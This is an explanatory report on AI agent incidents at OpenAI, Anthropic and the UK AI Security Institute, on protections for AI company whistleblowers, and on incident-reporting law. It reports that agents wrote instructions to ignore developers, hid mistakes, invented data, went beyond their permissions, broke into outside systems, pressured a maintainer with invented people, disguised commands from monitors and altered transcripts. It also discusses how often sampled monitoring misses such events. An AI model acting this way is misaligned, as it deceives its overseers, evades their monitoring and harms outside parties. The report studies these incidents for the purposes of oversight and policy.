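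The first six reports describe a range of misbehaviour. An unreleased model wrote instructions into 27 summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from its developers. During another model's training, agents hid mistakes and proposed inventing missing data. A third model looked for other people's leaked access keys, still could not find the earnings figures it needed, and made some up. The remaining reports cover the message board on OpenAI's internal systems and two kinds of unauthorised uploads to public websites.

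Most of these incidents harmed nobody outside the company, so they are close to the near misses that other industries try to collect. OpenAI also published them without an outside victim or journalist having forced each one into the open, though it did so less than two weeks after the wiki story. They had taken a long time to appear:

| Incident | Began | Became public | Delay | First made public by |
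|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | 16 July | 5 days | Hugging Face |
| German wiki | 24 May | 4 September | 103 days | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| Search for leaked keys and invented earnings data | 15 May | 16 September | 124 days | OpenAI |
| Earliest upload to a public website | October 2025 | 16 September | About 11 months | OpenAI |

OpenAI said the six reports covered behaviour it had observed in the last six months, although the earliest upload was about eleven months old. The company may not have discovered that case until the spring. If so, much of the delay came from a failure to notice it, not from reluctance to report it. OpenAI could settle such questions by publishing when each case happened and when an employee first saw it.

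### Anthropic's intrusions

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it available. In the most serious case, a model published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

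According to Lemieux and Abouzeid's summary of Anthropic's reports, the first report covered three incidents, and a later review found a fourth that the company's initial search of its records had missed. Anthropic's checks before releasing the models had not flagged this behaviour either. Both were failures to notice, and the fourth case shows that a company can miss an incident even when looking for one.

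Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it blamed mistakes in running the tests and in the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, more than misalignment in the models themselves. One reason it gave was that the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased, because they had interpreted the evidence selectively, in a way that justified carrying on.

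Like NORAD's story of the faulty chip, Anthropic's first explanation attributed the trouble to equipment that engineers could easily fix. Unlike the Pentagon in 1979, Anthropic published its revised view within six weeks. METR was also reviewing the case, which gave outsiders a chance to test the new explanation. The available accounts do not show how long Anthropic's staff had known about any of the incidents before 30 July, so its speed is hard to compare with OpenAI's.

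### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July. It had deliberately given agents internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took 19 actions that the Institute had not authorised. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 35 runs.

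In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. This was a near miss in the strict sense, because the last safeguard was people outside the Institute who had not agreed to take part in a test.

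The Institute published an account of the test. Lemieux and Abouzeid quote its summary that the agent "took these actions to complete the task it had been set". The Institute also noted that nobody had specifically told the agent to stay off the open internet or avoid tricking people.

The Institute risked some embarrassment by publishing, since it had designed the test and some of the instructions were faulty, but it has no model to sell and its job is to find dangerous behaviour. It said the faults did not fully explain what happened, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. It also published the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, which the companies' incident reports mostly omit. Readers can therefore work out that about 8 per cent of the runs contained an unsanctioned action, whereas a list of incidents alone would not show how common they are.

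That rate applies only to the test conditions, which the Institute says do not reflect how companies release their models. When Anthropic replayed its own incidents, newer models acted harmfully in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic chose situations in which a model had already misbehaved, so these rates do not show how often agents misbehave in other tests.

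### How many incidents remain unseen

Nobody has a sound estimate of how many agent incidents have gone undetected or unreported. Lemieux and Abouzeid compiled 18 incidents from the public record, but they say their collection cannot show how common such behaviour is. It includes only incidents that somebody both noticed and disclosed, and it lacks the number of runs for all but the Institute's test. OpenAI similarly warns that its own reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs".

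The public record appears to be far from complete. Time quoted an OpenAI employee as saying of the Hugging Face breach that internally "related incidents have been happening for a while", a quotation Blumenthal repeats. Transluce, an independent laboratory, searched the records of a public website-scanning service and found agents probing data providers for weaknesses on three occasions in May and June. It traced the same pattern back to 6 March, more than two months before the first message on OpenAI's internal board.

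Volunteers joined the search after the wiki story. On 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported that they had found several more websites with traces of agents that seemed to be OpenAI's. They were still finding new ones the next day, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). They could find only what agents had left in public view, and most training and testing happens on private computers that outsiders cannot inspect.

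The companies can look there, but they do not check everything. When agents at OpenAI began writing instructions to conceal their mistakes, a monitor that checked 20 per cent of the training samples detected the behaviour six weeks later. Even a perfect monitor with that coverage has an 80 per cent chance of missing something that happens once, but only about a 1 per cent chance of missing something that happens 20 times (0.8 to the power of 20). Such monitoring will find repeated misbehaviour but will usually miss a rare event, which could be serious.

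If OpenAI published the list of affected websites that Blumenthal has requested, outsiders could make a better estimate by comparing it with the sites that volunteers found, much as auditors can compare a plant's incident reports with its logs. The estimate would be too optimistic if OpenAI and the volunteers tended to find the same conspicuous cases, such as wikis with thousands of posts.

In August, Casar asked OpenAI how many times in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events it had disclosed to anyone. The answers would help measure the gap between what the company notices and what it reports. Casar wrote in September that OpenAI had not answered.

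Agents can also tamper with the records of their own behaviour, unlike the equipment in a chemical plant, and routine monitoring can miss what they do. According to Casar's letter, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach found agents faking records of their actions and trying to alter transcripts. In an Anthropic experiment that Lemieux and Abouzeid describe, one agent declined part of its task and other agents followed its example. The usual measurements looked normal, and the researchers took three days to notice.

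Written reasoning has been one of the best sources of evidence about such behaviour, because OpenAI's monitors read it and its investigators used it to reconstruct the July attack. But it may become less useful. Nolan reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the company's own evaluations found a substantial decline in how much the model's reasoning could reveal about misbehaviour. If that decline continues, more incidents could go unreported than before, even if a company discloses every one it knows about.

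## AI company employees who report safety problems

When an incident leaves no public trace, outsiders may never hear of it unless someone at the company tells them. An employee can report it to a manager, a regulator, an outside researcher or a journalist. Telling a manager carries the least risk but may achieve nothing. Reporting to a journalist may achieve more, but the employee can lose their job and, at OpenAI until 2024, much of what they had already earned.

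### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that gave them a share of its future profits. The units vested over time, which normally means that employees keep them after leaving. But OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a "general release" within 60 days, and anyone who refused could lose their vested units. The release barred signers from disparaging the company or revealing the release's terms, and required them to settle disputes in private arbitration. OpenAI also decided who could take part in the annual sales where former staff sold their units, so even people who had signed had reason to stay on good terms with the company.

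The release was itself confidential, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they had nothing to say or because they had promised not to speak.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his vested equity at nearly $2 million, and *OpenAI exodus* reports that it made up 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Refusing left him free to criticise the company, but an ordinary confidentiality agreement still barred him from revealing what he had learned there.

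OpenAI backed down after Vox reported the terms in May 2024. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Even if OpenAI never took back any equity, a former employee with most of their savings at stake could hardly have counted on keeping it.

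### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little help, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

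The letter, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted, asked companies for four commitments:

- They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay.
- They would create an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
- They would let staff raise such concerns openly, provided that they protected trade secrets.
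- They would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The last request asked the most of companies, since an employee could decide too early that the other routes had failed.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). It had opened the hotline only that April. Employees can use a company-run hotline to alert leaders to a problem, but it does not help an employee who thinks the leaders are causing the problem.

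Platformer complained that the signers called OpenAI reckless without offering many details. The criticism is fair, because readers could not judge whether the company was hiding anything serious. But people bound by confidentiality agreements have good reason to leave out details, and the letter was about those agreements.

### The Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI published its revised Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January 2026. It covers everyone who works for the company, including interns and contractors, and it treats misconduct and AI safety differently.

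When an employee reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, assign it to a team with no conflict of interest, and normally update the employee within 30 days. Misconduct here means a breach of the law or company policy, or a workplace health and safety risk.

OpenAI's policy defines an "AI Safety Concern" as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm its customers, third parties or society. The compliance team consults experts and assesses whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may then pass the concern to senior leaders or a board committee, or conclude that the right people are already making the decision. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation, and the policy sets no deadline for it.

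This could work well when a warning has failed to reach the right people, as happened before the break-in at Hugging Face. It would help less when an employee thinks well-informed leaders have made a dangerous choice. OpenAI's reason is that people can disagree about AI safety in good faith. That is true, but the executives whose plans the concern might delay still make the final judgement.

OpenAI bans retaliation, which it defines as adverse action taken because someone used their rights under its policy, or to discourage people from raising concerns. This includes subtle treatment, such as isolating someone. Employees do not have to be right about a concern, as long as they reasonably believe it.

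OpenAI's policy also lets staff go to an "outside authority" without telling the company first. It lists government agencies and Congress, and points staff to the California attorney general's hotline. It does not list journalists or independent evaluators such as METR. Staff in the European Union have a limited right to go public, for instance if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. Otherwise the policy counts "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct. An employee can therefore describe an incident to a senator with the company's promise of protection, but might lose their job for describing it to an outside researcher without permission.

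### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to restrict what staff tell outsiders. A competitor could copy a training method from a careless disclosure. OpenAI says its technology matters to American national security, so it forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure. Details of how an AI agent escaped from a test could also help attackers.

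Users' privacy is another reason. People tell chatbots about their health, work and families, and an employee who copied conversations to prove that a model had misbehaved might expose private details about people who had done nothing wrong. The policy lists misuse of customer data as misconduct.

Confidentiality can even help outside investigators, just as it helps airlines pool safety data. An AI company will probably show an evaluator more if it trusts its own staff to follow rules about what they pass on.

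But these reasons apply mainly to details such as code, passwords and private conversations. An employee can usually say that agents left a test environment and used someone else's website without revealing how the company trains its models. The "Right to Warn" letter accepted that staff should protect trade secrets, but disputed whether a company alone should decide that a warning was too secret to share.

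### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). A spokesperson said in a statement to CBS News that the company's investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Bot Mutiny reported that two days later neither the organisation's name nor the information was public (*OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026).

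The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his reply, "Talking to METR was my job." According to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented, OpenAI was writing its internal policies for it as the work went on, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time.

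Balesni also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. He had been a founding member of Apollo Research, an organisation that studies misalignment. At OpenAI he was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' written reasoning useful for monitoring, which meant talking to many people outside the company. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

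Wang, a programme manager who had earlier led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, gave a different account. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email so that she could help with recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the executive's messages stayed mixed with her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes. She says OpenAI cited her accessing the executive's email as the reason for dismissing her.

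OpenAI responded on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the three had violated clear policies but did not specify which ones. It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

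### What remains unproven

The two sides may agree about much of what happened. Korbak and Balesni accept that they talked extensively to outsiders, and Wang accepts that she opened an email meant for someone else. The two sides disagree about whether the company had authorised the conversations and whether Wang should have been dismissed for her mistake. To judge these disputes, an outsider would need to know what information Korbak and Balesni shared, what their managers had approved, and which written rules applied at the time.

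OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy does not explain how an employee gets permission to share information with an evaluator, although the company calls its policies "clear". The letter calls on OpenAI to set out such rules. The company may have clearer internal documents, and it may be unable to describe the violations publicly without exposing the same sensitive information. It could still tell each of the three in writing which rule they broke.

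OpenAI's motives for the dismissals are also in dispute. Balesni believes the company dismissed the employees for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. In an opinion article, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) point to the timing. Altman had said on 12 September that giving evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea, and two days before the dismissals OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord committing companies to outside audits. The article accuses OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly firing people for doing so.

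The timing looks bad for OpenAI, but it is weak evidence of motive. The people who wrote the article help AI whistleblowers and are not neutral. Their accusation also does not fit Wang, who says her dismissal concerned an executive's email. METR had published its Hugging Face findings a month earlier, so the dismissals could not have suppressed them. Korbak's account is consistent with OpenAI's claim that the dismissals were not about speaking out, because a company can object to how someone shares information without objecting to the safety concern behind it.

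The three also deny leaking material to The Information, which published an article on 1 September about how OpenAI built its Astra model. They mention rumours about a shared memo from the board and say OpenAI never raised this with them.

The dismissals could silence other staff even if they were justified. Employees who don't know exactly which rule a colleague broke can't be sure how to avoid breaking it. If they know only that he talked to METR and that a security guard then walked him out of the building, they may decide to tell METR as little as possible. The letter says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. This claim comes from people with a grievance, but it is plausible because OpenAI's staff had been fairly outspoken. According to the letter, 394 of them had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier".

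OpenAI had dismissed a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, on similar grounds in 2024. He said its main official reason was that he had leaked information in a document he shared with outside researchers. But he also said OpenAI told him that he was dismissed rather than just warned because of a memo he had written about its security, according to *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*. This too is one side's account. Such cases are hard to judge because, if an employee has both broken a rule and annoyed the company's leaders, only the leaders may know which led to the dismissal.

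In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation.

On 23 October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still described the three researchers' case as a dispute over how staff can work with outside evaluators.

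### The lawsuit against xAI

A court can sometimes overcome this difficulty, because it can order a company to hand over its emails and require its managers to testify under oath. Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in a California state court on 9 June 2026.

Kim alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored this and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted for xAI's chatbot, Grok. He says Ba abruptly dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. The two companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

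Kim's claims are allegations, and he filed them three days before SpaceX was due to sell shares to the public, when bad publicity would have been especially unwelcome. The timing of his dismissal would support his case if it is as he describes, but xAI may have had other reasons for dismissing him.

Kim's lawyers argue that he warned that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would commit illegal acts, from discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. They probably put it this way because California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal, and a warning that a lawful product is dangerous may not qualify. California's law on frontier AI goes further, but it took effect in January 2026, after Kim lost his job.

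### Whom California's law protects

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, bars developers of frontier models from punishing employees for certain disclosures or using contracts to prevent those disclosures. It covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

They may report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic" risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists. They may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

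The Act also makes retaliation easier to prove. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure probably contributed to their dismissal, the company has to produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the law narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. "Illusion" is too strong, because the law still covers employees whose job is to assess a model's dangers, and they are often the people who know most about them. But whoever happens to be working at the time can also notice a near miss. A security responder who investigates alerts would probably qualify for protection. An engineer who noticed agents' messages to one another while training a model might not, and a contractor would not.

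The harm threshold is a more serious limitation. The break-in at Hugging Face later showed that a message board where agents swap test answers is worth reporting, but few people would have seen such a board as a threat to 50 lives. An employee who waited until the danger looked catastrophic would report it late.

SB 53 would probably not help the three researchers from OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni probably held jobs that the Act covers, but it does not protect what they told METR, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of the company. They would have to show that OpenAI dismissed them for concerns they had raised with their managers or the government. Wang's account of the email does not involve a disclosure of danger.

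### Federal proposals

The United States has no general whistleblower law for employees of private companies. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. Other federal laws protect private-sector employees, but only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as financial fraud.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to people who work on AI. Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to pass a stronger version, note that courts have not read the phrase as requiring a catastrophe. The bill would also stop companies from making staff agree in advance to settle whistleblower disputes in private arbitration, as OpenAI's old exit agreement did. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly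 the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

| | Who it protects | What they may report | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | All staff, including contractors | Misconduct, or any good-faith concern that its AI could cause harm | The company and government bodies |
| SB 53 | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Violations of the Act, or a danger from a catastrophic risk | Managers, colleagues who can act, the attorney general and federal authorities |
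| Grassley's bill | AI employees, and contractors in the defence bill version | Violations of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public or national security | The company and government bodies |

OpenAI's policy is the broadest of the three on paper, but OpenAI can change it and investigates complaints of breaches itself. Grassley's bill would give staff at every AI company an enforceable right, but it was still a proposal in August 2026. None of the three gives American staff a general right to take confidential information to an independent evaluator or a journalist.

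Senators were also negotiating a wider AI safety bill that September. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that sources told Semafor the main motive was an Anthropic researcher's resignation over fears that AI could get out of control. Resigning publicly can evidently influence Congress, but the company then loses someone who could have noticed the next incident.

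Congress could also weaken existing protections. A House draft from June would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and the Senate draft would override them too (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). If a federal law displaced SB 53's whistleblower provisions without replacing them, AI company employees in California would be less protected.

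## What the law requires AI companies to report

AI companies often have no legal duty to report a near miss. California and the European Union both require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents to officials, but most of their rules apply only after an incident has caused serious harm.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which protects some AI employees who raise concerns, also requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It defines frontier developers as those training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

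Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage).
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

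The first three require actual harm, so only the fourth can cover a near miss.

The report can be very short. It has to give the date, a plain statement of what happened, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, but it does not have to explain the cause.

The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each failure to report, but only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company just above that threshold, that maximum is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the Act sets no fine for them.

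Large developers must also send the office, normally every three months, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Officials might learn about worrying behaviour in tests from these summaries, but they cover the company's conclusions about risk and need not list individual events.

New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it was not due to take effect until January 2027.

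### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones on the European market. Their developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where relevant. The duty began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

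Companies can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code sets a deadline for each kind of harm, counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
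| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company must also report if it has good reason to suspect that its model was responsible. It must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident. These reports give officials far more information than California's form does.

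The code does not require companies to report near misses separately. A company has to include data on near misses only in a report on a serious incident, and only if they seem connected to that incident and the company found them while monitoring a model already on the market. The AI Office might therefore never learn of near misses in tests of an unreleased model.

Article 73 of the Act sets separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists creating an early warning system as one aim of these rules. But the rules too cover only serious incidents, so the warning may come after someone has been hurt.

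### Three events at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents caused three events in 2026 that show where these definitions draw the line.

In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents using an improvised message board and going online without permission. Nobody had been hurt, so only the California definition involving deception could apply. The agents had got round a restriction, but OpenAI has not described them as deceiving the company at that stage, and few people would have thought that exchanging messages made a catastrophe materially more likely. Under the EU code it was at most a near miss. OpenAI almost certainly had no duty to report it to California or the EU.

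The German wiki is a slightly harder case because agents there exchanged advice on avoiding OpenAI's restrictions, which comes closer to subverting the company's controls. California would still have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the deception increased the risk of a catastrophe. In Europe, someone could argue that taking over the site was a cyberattack, but the code requires a "serious" breach, and hardly anyone used the wiki.

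The July break-in at Hugging Face fits the EU category for cyberattacks much better. OpenAI recognised its role on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) also considers the break-in reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The Act may not apply because it regulates models that companies put on the market, and most of the agents ran on an internal research model. The case for reporting seems stronger under the code, which is meant to cover a model's whole life, including development before release, but companies do not have to sign it.

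The break-in fits California's definition poorly. The agents attacked another company without human supervision, but nobody died and there is no sign of damage approaching $1 billion, so deception is again the only possible ground for reporting it. Hochberg (2026) explains in *Fixed or just hidden?* that the agents wrongly believed the test's scorer would check their transcripts, and that they disguised some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts investigators examined. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests probably does not apply.

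OpenAI could argue that none of the tampering it saw affected the logs its graders or monitors read, and that the agents therefore did not subvert its monitoring. But the law refers to deceptive techniques used "to subvert" controls, which may include failed attempts. It would also matter whether the agents' behaviour showed an increased risk of catastrophe, and their ability to break into a company unaided suggests it did. OpenAI probably should have reported the incident, but a court could reasonably disagree. If the 15 days began on 20 July, the deadline was 4 August.

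According to The Next Web, California's attorney general is reportedly investigating the break-in, and 15 states have demanded that evidence be preserved. Even if OpenAI should have reported the July break-in to both governments, neither government's rules would have required it to report the warning signs in May, when officials could still have asked it to stop the tests.

### OpenAI's report to the European Commission

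The incident report that the Commission confirmed receiving from OpenAI on 7 September presumably concerned the wiki. It may have covered Hugging Face instead or as well, because the spokesman's statement, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), does not specify the incident.

Hennis (2026) suggests in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI may have done more than the law required, which would count in the company's favour.

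In another case, a Commission spokesman confirmed later in September that OpenAI had sent no formal report about a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Because the threshold is unclear, a missing report is not good evidence that OpenAI was hiding something, but officials also cannot rely on companies to report every incident they would want to know about.

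In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and the intrusions by Anthropic's models into three organisations. The office had judged the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as the first test of the office's enforcement powers.

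Officials can use such requests to ask about precursors as well as the incident itself, but someone first has to give them a reason to ask.

### What the public and investors can see

California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so a journalist cannot use that law to find out whether OpenAI filed one. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. In the EU, companies report incidents to authorities, not the public.

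California's legislators gave a sensible reason for exempting the reports from public disclosure, which is that publishing one could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Companies may also write more frankly if they know competitors will not read their reports. But other developers may need the information to fix the same weakness in their systems. SB 53 lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention other AI companies. If one company reported a precursor to an accident at another, the second company might learn nothing from it, just as the operators of Three Mile Island learned nothing from the precursor at Davis-Besse.

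Disclosures to investors are public, but they serve a different purpose. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is "material", or important to investors. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a Reuters guide to American law, describes these rules.

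The four days begin when the company decides that an incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. A near miss that caused no loss will usually not be material, even if it alarms engineers. The rule also does not apply to companies that have not sold shares to the public. Anthropic was only preparing to do so in September 2026.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined over 30,000 filings from more than 7,000 public companies over five years. The share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to over 43 per cent in 2024. Companies most often cited legal and competitive risks, and many statements were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing to reduce those risks.

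This study counts warnings about what might happen, so it cannot show how many actual incidents companies disclosed. A company can truthfully warn investors that its models might misbehave without saying how often they already have. The rise in warnings may also reflect wider use of AI and lawyers copying each other's wording.

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, want the SEC to define which AI incidents are material. Their examples include systematic model failures, major service outages and errors that a company must correct for many customers. This would make it harder for companies to dismiss serious failures as immaterial, but agents leaving notes for each other in a private test would probably still not count as material.

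### Federal bills and the White House accord

No federal law generally requires AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their systems. Merken and Scarcella note that other laws could apply. State laws cover notifying people when their personal data is stolen, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers about safety. But a company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if there has been no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors.

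One bill in Congress would require companies to report AI behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. It would cover much of what OpenAI's staff saw in May, depending on how Congress defined such an attempt. Senators were also considering a proposal to let the commerce secretary demand evidence that companies are taking reasonable precautions. That could show officials how a company looks for incidents, but it would not require the company to report them.

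Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that by the end of September Congress was at an impasse and President Trump opposed new legislation. If Congress did create a reporting system at least as strict as California's, SB 53 would let the state accept compliance with the federal system instead.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. As Merken and Scarcella had noted two weeks earlier, lawmakers had been debating stronger controls since the Hugging Face incident. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of safeguards:

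1. Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them accessing computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and the company fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

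These steps could help with several failures at OpenAI. A board committee with its own source of information might have learned about the message boards that were unknown to the leaders handling the July outage. An outside auditor might have asked why monitoring software was not running on the hacking tests. But none of the four layers requires a company to report an incident to a regulator, another company or the public.

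The accord also has no announced enforcement mechanism. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would "be policing each other". That would be hard to do without hearing about each other's incidents. The accord does allow for a stronger system later. It includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", which Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard quote in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

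### Designing a reporting system

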